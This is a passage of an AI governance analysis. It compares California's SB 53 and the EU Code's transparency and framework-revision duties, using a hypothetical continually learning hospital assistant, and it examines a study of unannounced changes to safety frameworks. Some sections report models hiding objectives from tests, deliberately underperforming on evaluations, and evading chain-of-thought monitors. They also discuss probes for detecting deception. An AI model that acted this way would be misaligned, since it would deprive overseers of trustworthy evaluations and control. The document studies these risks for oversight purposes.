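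Under the act, only office staff with a specific need to know may read these internal-use summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The act lets the office and the Attorney General forward incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't mention forwarding the summaries.

Companies can publish similar information themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company protected the model during internal use by encrypting stored copies, restricting access at first, and running a monitoring system that alerts staff who can stop a task.

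A quarterly schedule would still work after all four architecture changes, because it doesn't depend on a release date or on any feature of the model. But the company has to summarize only the assessments it has made, so a superficial assessment leads to a superficial summary. The duty is also limited to the company's own use of its models, so California's only regularly scheduled reports would not cover changes in a model that learned while customers were using it.

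### Filling in the forms for a model that keeps learning

Suppose a large frontier developer leases an assistant to 1,000 hospitals in California and Europe on 1 March. The assistant drafts discharge letters and plans follow-up care in English and Spanish. Every night, each hospital's copy updates its own weights using that day's cases. Training the model before release took more than 10^26 operations, so SB 53 clearly applies. Because some of the hospitals are in Europe, the company also fills in the EU form. The table compares the company's entries on 1 March with the facts 180 nights later, on 28 August.

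| Field | Entry on 1 March | Facts on 28 August |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (both) | 1 March | Every copy in use dates from the previous night |
| Languages (SB 53) | English and Spanish | Some copies have learned Vietnamese; others have become worse at Spanish |
| Intended uses (both) | Discharge letters and follow-up care | Some copies have learned to suggest drug doses, because doctors kept asking |
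| Results of risk assessment (SB 53) | The version tested in February is below every capability threshold | The copies have passed through 180,000 later versions, all untested |
| Authenticity (EU) | A hash of the model file | No hospital's copy matches it |
| Amount of training data (EU) | 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | Still 1.5 × 10^13 tokens after rounding |
| Training time (EU) | 90 days | Training has not finished |

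The contact details and output type (text) are still correct. Most of the other entries were accurate in March, but they describe a model that hospitals no longer use.

The training-data figure is misleading in a less obvious way. If each hospital's cases come to 2 million tokens a day, the copies together learn from:

1,000 × 180 × (2 × 10^6) = 3.6 × 10^11 tokens

Adding these tokens to the original 1.5 × 10^13 gives 1.536 × 10^13, which still rounds to 1.5 × 10^13 at the two significant figures the form requires. The company could recalculate the entry every night and it would stay the same, even if the extra tokens had changed the advice patients receive.

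The authenticity field works better. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. An inspector could use the hash to tell that a hospital's copy was no longer the documented model, but not what had changed or whether the change mattered.

Fields that allow free text would hold up best. Under "design specifications of the training process", the company could explain what the copies learn from, which weights can change, and what stops a copy from learning something dangerous. The Model Report must also include the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The company could write that those reasons would no longer hold if any copy exceeded a set score in a monthly hacking test. That entry would still be useful in August, as long as the company ran the test.

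The other three architecture changes cause fewer problems for the EU documents. Both documents apply to a covered model trained with little compute. The form has a field for the compute a model needs to perform a standard task, which becomes more informative as developers move compute from training to use. The form also lets a company specify types of input and output other than text, images, audio and video, so it could list sensor readings and valve settings for the agent that runs a chemical plant. The Model Report's list of topics to refuse would be empty for that agent, and officials would need an engineer to interpret the five samples from each test. For a model that reasons in numbers, the samples would show what the model did but reveal little about why.

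### When a model is "substantially modified"

SB 53 doesn't define the "substantially modified version" that requires a new transparency report. Each large developer writes its own definition in its framework. A smaller frontier developer also has to publish new reports, but without a framework it doesn't have to explain how it decides which modifications are substantial.

A definition that suits occasional upgrades can fail when a model changes gradually. Suppose the company treats the hospital assistant as substantially modified when its score on a hacking test rises by 5 points, and the score rises by 0.1 points every night. If the company compares each version with the previous night's, no version qualifies, although the score is 18 points higher by 28 August. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, it needs a new report every 50 nights, or three in that period.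 A legislature could let companies decide how large a change must be and still require them to measure it from the last version they reported on.

The company would also have to decide which of the 1,000 copies to test. Testing all of them would be expensive, but a small sample could miss a copy that had learned something dangerous at one hospital.

Under the EU Code measures that Samwald and colleagues set out, a company must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risk has materially weakened. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, more compute at the time of use, a serious incident, and a better test that casts doubt on the old results. This covers cases that a narrow reading of "modified" could miss, such as a model that becomes more dangerous when someone connects it to laboratory equipment, even though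 its weights haven't changed.

The Code is harder to apply to nightly learning. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish a full risk assessment before putting the new version on the market. The company chose to let the hospital assistant learn, but it doesn't choose what a copy learns on a particular night. Requiring a full assessment each night, as if every update were deliberate, would in practice prohibit this kind of learning, but if no update counted as deliberate, the company could wait until it noticed a problem.

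As a compromise, the company could assess the learning process before release, limit how far any copy may change, and freeze a copy that reaches the limit. The Code also generally requires a new report every six months for a company's most capable models, which would reveal some changes the company had missed.

OpenAI's always-on agents, called "dots", are already a borderline case under SB 53, which doesn't settle whether a product like this is a modified model or only a new use of an old one. The agents run on Astra, a model OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. A chatbot and an agent that works all day could carry quite different risks, even with identical weights. OpenAI documented the agents on 29 September by adding an appendix to Astra's system card. SB 53 allows this, since a transparency report can form part of a larger document.

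### What a test result covers

A test result applies to one version of a model under particular conditions. OpenAI acknowledges several of these conditions in Astra's card. It ran one set of safety tests without the additional safeguards that its products add. Many of the test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the error rates don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. Scores for older models may come from later versions than those first released. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly.

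Readers also need to know whether the model they are using is the one the company tested. Ristea and Mavroudis argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) that a model's name often doesn't establish this. The name refers to a service made up of weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings and hardware, and the provider can change any of these without changing the name.

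They tested the most detailed identifier that OpenAI offered, a "fingerprint" returned with each answer and meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names, always sending the same prompt with the same settings. Some of the names included a date, which customers commonly take to mean a fixed version. The most stable dated name returned 37 different fingerprints, and the least stable name returned 223. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of any model's answers.

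This result shows that outsiders couldn't use the fingerprint to confirm that they were testing the model described in the system card. It doesn't establish that the models behaved differently from one day to the next. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint represents and has since marked it as obsolete, and some of the changes may have been routine server work.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two remedies. A provider could run the model in secure hardware that signs each answer and a record of the exact configuration, or outsiders could regularly send test questions and look for changes in the answers. The signed record is stronger evidence but needs the provider's cooperation, while a dishonest provider could tune a model to pass test questions it recognised. The hospital assistant's signed record would differ every morning, so an official would know the February test no longer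 covered the copy in use, but would still need a new test to find out whether that copy was safe.

### Whether tests of behaviour can show that a danger is absent

Some of the most serious questions about a model concern things that it doesn't do in a test. Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent trials without once trying to disable its monitoring. A standard statistical rule gives an upper limit for the true rate:

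upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials = 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

This is the limit at 95% confidence. If customers used the model a million times a day in similar conditions, the result would be consistent with up to 3,000 attempts a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), of Lexsi Labs, turn this doubt into a general argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper that reports no experiment. They accept that tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability, and can measure bias or reliability under specified conditions. They object to using these tests to verify that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same record as a model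 that never had one, so an official can't tell from the record which kind of model was tested.

The argument can be put in terms of probability. Suppose an official believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the test. If a model with a hidden objective also always passes, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. If the test catches such a model half the time, a pass is informative:

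P(hidden objective, given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5.3%

Ten independent tests of the same quality would reduce the chance to about 0.01%.

This is also the basis of the best objection to the paper, an objection that Seth and Sankarapu discuss. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices make decisions based on probabilities and don't demand proof that a danger is absent. Good behavioural tests, combined in a structured safety case, could provide such probabilities for AI. Seth and Sankarapu respond that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas frontier AI has no comparable limits.

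The reply refutes the claim that officials can learn nothing about hidden objectives from behavioural tests. But it depends on knowing how often a test catches a model that is hiding something, and on the tests being independent. A model that recognised one test would probably recognise others, so ten passes might be little better evidence than one. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by training a model to have a secret objective and asking other teams to find it. Those estimates come from language models and would be of little use for a plant controller, for which researchers would have to build new examples.

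The paper rates 21 laws and other governance documents by comparing the access their evidence seems to require with the access outside evaluators normally get. It gives SB 53 its worst rating and the EU's systemic-risk duties a middle one, on the grounds that better access could close the European gap. The rating of SB 53 is open to question, because California requires a company to summarise its assessments and results, and a company could comply by reporting that its tests were inconclusive. The EU Code goes further and requires the company to justify in detail why the risk is acceptable. Still, officials and customers may read a list of passed tests in a transparency report as evidence of safety, whatever the statute requires.

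Seth and Sankarapu also propose that evaluators look inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the network's internal numbers, such as one that accompanies deceptive answers. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Probes require access to the model's internals, which SB 53 doesn't give evaluators. Seth and Sankarapu consider these methods too immature to close the gap alone and propose a voluntary trial. Secure hardware can already support parts of the trial for models of 7 to 70 billion weights, but not for the largest models.

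Any neural network has internal numbers, so evaluators could apply probes to a model that never wrote its reasoning down. They would have to retrain the probes for each new design and check them repeatedly on a model that kept learning. Training the probes would also require examples of deception, and while it is fairly clear what a deceptive chatbot answer looks like, it is much less clear what a deceptive valve setting would be.

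### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers now get some of their best evidence about a model's intentions by monitoring its chain of thought. An action that looks harmless in a log can look suspicious if the model has just written that it is trying to avoid detection.

In an ordinary transformer, the network design behind most language models, each token passes through a series of layers once. A model that needs many more steps has to write out intermediate results and read them back in, which makes monitoring possible. According to Kahn's report for Fortune, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026), part of Astra uses recurrent depth, a design researchers also call a looped transformer. Data passes through the same block of layers several times, and the model writes nothing down between passes.

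Looping also saves money. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about competitors copying the method and taking it further. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the looping and that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

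OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra is less monitorable than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial".

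These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do more than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. Astra may behave better or, to the extent that the monitors rely on the chain of thought, it may reveal less. Lower monitorability makes it harder to tell which explanation is right.

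The comparison with Sol doesn't show that looping caused the decline, because the two models differ in many other ways. Pachocki may be right that monitoring would have become harder anyway. In mid-2025, he and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. After Astra, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its written reasoning.

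The public first learned about Astra's design from a news report in The Information. The three-paragraph section on data and training in Astra's system card doesn't mention looping, and nothing in SB 53's list of fields required OpenAI to include it. The EU Code's Model Report, by contrast, has to outline the architecture, and the Code lists new architectures and less readable reasoning as examples of information that the AI Office should receive. European officials may therefore read in a confidential report about a change that Californians have to learn about from journalists.

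But the EU Code's provision for access to reasoning would lose its effect without attracting much notice. Companies must give some outside evaluators access to the chains of thought of their most capable models "if available". If a model reasoned entirely in numbers, the company would have no chains of thought to hand over and would still comply. A more robust rule would require the company to give evaluators another way to examine why the model acted as it did, or to state that none exists.

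### What companies disclose in practice

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers score each company's disclosures about its flagship model on about 100 indicators. One of the original indicators, from Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, is whether the company discloses the wages it pays data labelers.

For the December 2025 edition, seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on their own models, and the research team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The average score was 40 out of 100. Stanford University (2025) describes three clusters of companies, scoring around 75, 35 and 15. IBM scored highest.

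The average had been 37 in October 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since then partly reflects changes in the measurement. In 2025 the team revised its indicators for the first time, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But some companies' scores also fell sharply. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta went from 60 to 31, and attributes the differences between companies mainly to their own priorities rather than to industry-wide incentives. The models in the 2025 edition, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, came out before SB 53 took effect, so the scores are a baseline for judging the law's effects.

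Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* finds that companies are most secretive about training data and training compute. A company could comply fully with SB 53 without disclosing either, so the act won't close these gaps. The EU form requires both, but the public sees only a separate summary of the training content. Commercial pressure may achieve more. The index also finds that companies selling mainly to other businesses earn about five times as many points for disclosing how they build their models, possibly because business customers ask for this information before they buy.

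Publishing the missing figures once would help readers compare today's models, whose training data is fixed when they go on sale. For the hospital assistant, readers would also need to know what each copy had learned since then and who had checked it.

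## How frameworks are revised, and what happened when models changed

A developer that changes its architecture will probably start from its existing safety framework. Some sentences will fit the new system, but the company will have to rewrite others, such as a target for refusal rates, which would be meaningless for a plant controller. The old framework is useful after the change only if the company revises it well. Revision also gives the company a chance to drop promises that still fit but have become expensive, and outsiders may struggle to tell those cuts from necessary changes.

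### When the law requires a revision

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the company makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the framework must also cover how the company revisits it, "including any criteria that trigger updates". The act doesn't define "material modification" or specify what a justification must contain. It also doesn't stop a company from weakening a commitment it no longer wants to keep and then complying with the new version.

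If a company finishes the yearly review of its framework on 10 January and releases its first continually learning assistant the next day, it can wait until the following January to review the framework again, unless its own criteria call for an earlier update. It can then take 30 days to publish the changes. The public would have only a framework that assumed fixed weights for about 13 months.

The EU Code ties revision to events as well as to the calendar. A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own compliance with it, "has been or will be materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give three examples of such grounds:

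- The company will materially change how it develops models, and can foresee that this will make the risk from at least one of them unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, involving its own model or a similar one, suggests that the risk is already unacceptable.
- The risk from a model has changed or probably will, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or the model has gained new abilities.

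The first example comes closest to naming an architecture change as a reason to revise, and it applies before the change happens. But a company that trusted its new design could decide that it foresaw no unacceptable risk. The third is harder to avoid, because if a company's monitors search a model's written reasoning and the company's next model reasons in numbers rather than words, one of its safeguards has plainly become less effective.

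The assessment must consider how the company expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months, and record any time it failed to follow its framework. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The company must send each update in full to the AI Office, under the same five-day deadline as the original framework.

Officials then need to know enough about the new technology to judge the revision. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code doubted that the AI Office was ready for this. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that following developments at the frontier is "nobody's job" at the office, and they propose a foresight unit. They also want the chapter to be reviewed regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

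### How much of a revision companies announce

Both sets of rules make companies explain their revisions, but neither requires a list of every change. In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much a reader could learn from the explanations alone. Zhu collected 43 versions of twelve companies' safety frameworks, along with the changelogs, announcements and marked-up copies that the companies had published with them. Nine of the versions were files that a company had replaced without changing the version label.

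Seven companies had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, which yielded 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Each was coded as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or added.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who carried it out, how firmly it bound the company, what the company disclosed, or what followed from a result. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened.

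Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. A change was announced if a reader of that account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. It was partly announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

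strict rate = (partly announced + silent) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes 20 material changes. It announces 7, partly announces 7 and does not announce the other 6. The rate of unannounced changes is (7 + 6) ÷ 20 = 65% under the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 6 ÷ 20 = 30% under the lenient measure, which leaves them out.

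The actual results were very close to this example. Across the eight pairs for which a company had published an account, 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30%) on the lenient one.

| Revision | Date of new version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
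| Google 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 edition | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four pairs were all from xAI, and Zhu found no published explanation of the changes in any of them. The last revision, in June 2026, made 44 material changes, although SB 53 had required developers to publish a justification for material modifications since January. The lack of an explanation doesn't by itself establish a breach, because SB 53 doesn't define "material modification" and applies the term to the framework as a whole, while Zhu counts changes to single commitments.

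Meta fully announced a serious weakening of its framework, reporting in its changelog that the consequence of a model reaching its "high" risk threshold had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. In its changelog, it mentioned only "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which Zhu codes as partly announced. The change also suggests that a legal minimum can lead a company to promise less frequent updates. OpenAI's 2023 framework committed it to continue enabling external research and government access. The 2025 version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

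Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments in all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so frameworks aren't simply shrinking. If the additions count as material changes too, those 230 make up slightly less than half of the total.

Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings, at 70% against 52% on the strict measure but only 33% against 30% on the lenient one. Companies therefore tended to mention the subject of a weakened commitment without saying that it had become weaker. The statistical test treats every change as independent, which Zhu acknowledges overstates precision because changes cluster within revisions, but the pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu does not infer intent, since changelog writers may simply be more interested in what they have added.

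Governance had the highest strict rate of Zhu's nine categories of commitment, at 78%, and the scope of evaluations had the lowest, at 46%. Zhu did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, readers are least likely to learn about changes to organisational rules, which a company has the least reason to alter when its models' architecture changes.

### How reliable the figures are

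Zhu, the study's only author, held the hypothesis, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's Claude models assisted with the first round of coding and carried out the later checks, so they helped to assess both Anthropic's own policy and its rivals'. No second person coded any of the material independently.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with Zhu's codes was between 0.92 and 1.00 on whether a change was material and on its direction. Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether the company had announced the change, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether to code a change as announced or partly announced. The strict rate depends on that distinction, though the other models' strict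 rates for the sample (52% and 55%) were close to Zhu's (58%).

When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides a document. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made the same measurement for safety plans in other industries, such as chemicals, so it is hard to know whether 64% is unusually high.

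The figures also leave out the revisions for which a company published a redline, a copy that marks every change to the text. Anthropic provides redlines for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision in the study.

### Two earlier shifts in how models work

No leading developer has yet replaced language models, so no framework has gone through a full architecture change. The closest precedents are reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, and long-running agents, which arrived in 2025 and 2026. Reasoning models made the compute used to run a model much more important, and they produced written reasoning that safety staff could search. Agents act on computers for long periods without a person approving each step.

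OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and Operator, an agent that clicks and types in a web browser, on 23 January 2025. These starting dates are partly arbitrary (Anthropic had released an experimental form of computer control three months before Operator), but they allow a rough measurement. The framework dates come from Zhu's list.

| Technical shift | Company | Relevant revision | Lag |
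|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | Google | 4 February 2025: proposes monitoring the model's written reasoning | 145 days |
| Reasoning models | Anthropic | 24 February 2026: drops a trigger based on compute | 530 days |
| Agents | OpenAI | 15 April 2025: covers agentic systems, including important ones used only internally | 82 days |
| Agents | Anthropic | 24 February 2026: plans to check development records for misconduct by AI as well as human insiders | 397 days |

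Google's revision was the most direct response to reasoning models. The company proposed automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as an initial safeguard against deception, and acknowledged that it might need other safeguards once a model could reason in ways that nobody could monitor. Google had therefore planned ahead in case the safeguard failed, which is unusual in these documents.

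Anthropic's lag was less serious than it looks. Version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, required a full assessment when a model was notably better at risk-relevant tests, defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms). It also required one after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements, measured in calendar time because Anthropic did "not yet have a metric" for their effect. Reasoning models owed much of their ability to such improvements, so the compute rule became less informative, but the six-month rule kept working because it depended less on the technology.

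In February 2026, Anthropic replaced both triggers with risk reports every three to six months. Its announcement described the new schedule but did not mention dropping the fourfold trigger.

Anthropic's first policy and OpenAI's 2023 framework both set thresholds for autonomous models before useful agents existed. When agents arrived, OpenAI revised its framework to cover agentic systems, but it also replaced the general category of model autonomy with a narrower one for AI that improves itself. The ability to work alone for long periods became a research topic with no threshold of its own. OpenAI's legal framework, which has tiers for loss of control, followed in May 2026, 490 days after the release of Operator.

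Anthropic has recently revised its rules for agents much faster. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, the company revised all the risk tiers in its compliance framework in March 2026, and the tier for automated AI research again in June and July. Quick revision makes the threshold more likely to fit current models. But Anthropic has removed the three earlier texts from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check whether each new threshold was higher or lower than the last.

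The lags ranged from under three months to over seventeen. They measure how long the wording took to change. The tests may have changed sooner, since companies had to assess each new model before releasing it. The companies don't attribute every revision in the table to the technical shift. Both shifts were milder than the four test cases because the models still used language and their weights stayed fixed after release. A company that had to replace most of its tests could easily take longer.

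### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

In the largest revision in Zhu's study, Anthropic gave up a commitment for reasons that had little to do with how models work. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic had already softened part of this commitment in version 2.0, in October 2024, by promising to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if the required safeguards weren't ready. Zhu codes this change as silent.

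In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy presents the more demanding safeguards separately, as recommendations for the whole industry.

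In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. The first is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

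Anthropic's second reason is that governments have been slow to act and policymakers have turned towards competitiveness and growth. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act together. The third reason is that one company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

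In exchange, the new version requires the regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances, and a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls nonbinding. The reports explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards fit together. They would probably be more useful after an architecture change than the old list of safety levels, because they have to describe the risk from whatever the company has built.

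Critics read the revision as a retreat under competitive pressure. Semafor titled its report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its own *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected this reaction. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving his personal views, he replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise.

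His reply answers the charge that Anthropic broke a rule, but it also means that outsiders had less reason to rely on the promise than many of them thought. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, and much of that harm comes from losing ground to rivals. The new condition removes the promise in that situation. The best argument for removing it is that a pause by one company might do little for safety if less careful rivals carried on, but Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise.

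Only the first of Anthropic's reasons would become stronger after an architecture change, because new and unproven tests would make a company's thresholds even more ambiguous. The other two concern politics and competition. But a company that wanted to drop a promise for competitive reasons could use an architecture change as a technical excuse.

SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to justify this revision, because the policy is voluntary. The company still published an explanation, which ran to more than 14,000 words by Zhu's count. By Zhu's strict measure, it didn't address 58 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

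The policy's voluntary status also weakens one of Zhu's arguments. Zhu finds that the strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after, and concludes that silence about changes did not fall once the duty to justify them began. But 86 of the 239 later changes come from version 3.0 of the policy, so the comparison is weak evidence of how companies revise the documents that the law covers.

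### Telling adaptation from weakening

Stelling and colleagues warn that without changelogs and justifications, outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptations from weakened commitments. Even when readers can compare the old and new texts, they may need to know what the old rule was for to judge whether a change strengthened or weakened it.

Zhu classifies the removal of Anthropic's compute trigger as a weakening. The change has a good technical justification, because a calendar schedule works for any architecture, while effective compute may not. The new schedule is also at least as frequent as the old six-month rule. But the compute trigger could have required an earlier assessment during rapid progress. If effective compute quadrupled every four months, it would grow eightfold in a six-month gap between reports.

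Google's threshold for automated AI research is a clearer case of weakening. In version 2.0, it covered AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates", though Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. A technical reason for the change is hard to find, because a doubling in the rate of progress would be just as informative if models worked differently.

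xAI's 2026 revision has elements of both. The old framework accepted a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which puts questions to a chatbot. That test would be useless for a plant controller, so removing it could be a sensible adaptation. But xAI replaced it with a general statement about acceptance criteria and a margin of security, which an outsider can't check for any kind of system.

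One way to judge a revision is to apply the old and new versions of the framework to the same past model and see whether the company would have had to act differently. Rules that depend on a new architecture can't be applied to the past model, so for those the company has to explain which danger the old rule addressed and what addresses it now.

Zhu proposes a duty that would help with this. Companies would have to list every material change to a commitment, together with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The company with the hospital assistant might publish a list like this one when it moved from a fixed model to one that keeps learning:

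| Old commitment | New commitment | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every version before release | Test a sample of copies every month | Weaker | Each copy changes every night |
| Encrypt the weights in the company's data centres | Encrypt them there and on every hospital's computers | Stronger | Copies now run outside the company |
| Tell the board about serious incidents within three days | None | Removed | None given |

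The first change is weaker but has a technical cause, so readers can debate whether a monthly sample is enough. The third has nothing to do with the architecture and would be easy to miss in a general announcement about "updating our processes for continual learning".

The duty would take little work. The company already has both texts, and listing even the 86 changes in version 3.0 would take about 22 hours at 15 minutes each. The duty also doesn't depend on any technology. Companies could argue about which changes are material, but the coders in Zhu's study agreed closely on that question and on the direction of changes. This is encouraging, although the coders were all models from one family following the same written rules.

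The law should require companies to list each material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or looser, even when they publish a redline. Zhu suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, which seems too generous. The redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy marked 15 passages for only five material changes, and readers couldn't tell from it whether two of those changes made the policy stricter or looser. If a company rewrote its framework for a new architecture, a redline would mark almost the whole document, and a list would be most useful then.

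A list would still leave companies free to weaken their commitments. It might also give them another reason to write vague ones, because they would then have fewer changes to report.

Companies could also avoid the duty by moving commitments between documents. In the revisions with a published account, eight commitments were relocated, and six of those moves counted as silent under the strict measure. The duty should therefore cover moves into and out of voluntary policies, and companies should have to keep every earlier version online. In Europe, the AI Office could start without a new law, because it already receives the full text of each update and could compile the lists itself. The public couldn't check the lists, because it sees at most a summary.

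## Who checks the documents, and what the first year of enforcement showed

From a full list of changes to a safety framework, readers could learn what a company now promises, but not whether it keeps its promises. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Since then, a watchdog group has accused a developer of breaking its framework, and a serious incident has tested the reporting rules. No penalty under the act had become public by the start of December. California sued OpenAI in November over attacks by the company's AI agents, and the caption of the complaint cited two older, more general laws.

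### How a promise becomes a duty

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so a developer that breaks its framework also breaks the law. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the act also bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about following their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

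This exemption would probably protect more mistakes after an architecture change. If the developer of the chemical-plant agent wrongly stated that its system could not help anyone make a nerve agent, it could argue that nobody yet knew how to test such systems for that ability. A chatbot developer would find the same mistake harder to excuse, because evaluators have spent years testing chatbots for it.

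Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under the act, which depend on the severity of the violation and are capped at $1 million per violation. They apply to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a banned statement, fail to report an incident or fail to follow their own framework. The act does not define what counts as one violation, so if a company promised to test each of ten models and tested none, a court might count one violation or ten.

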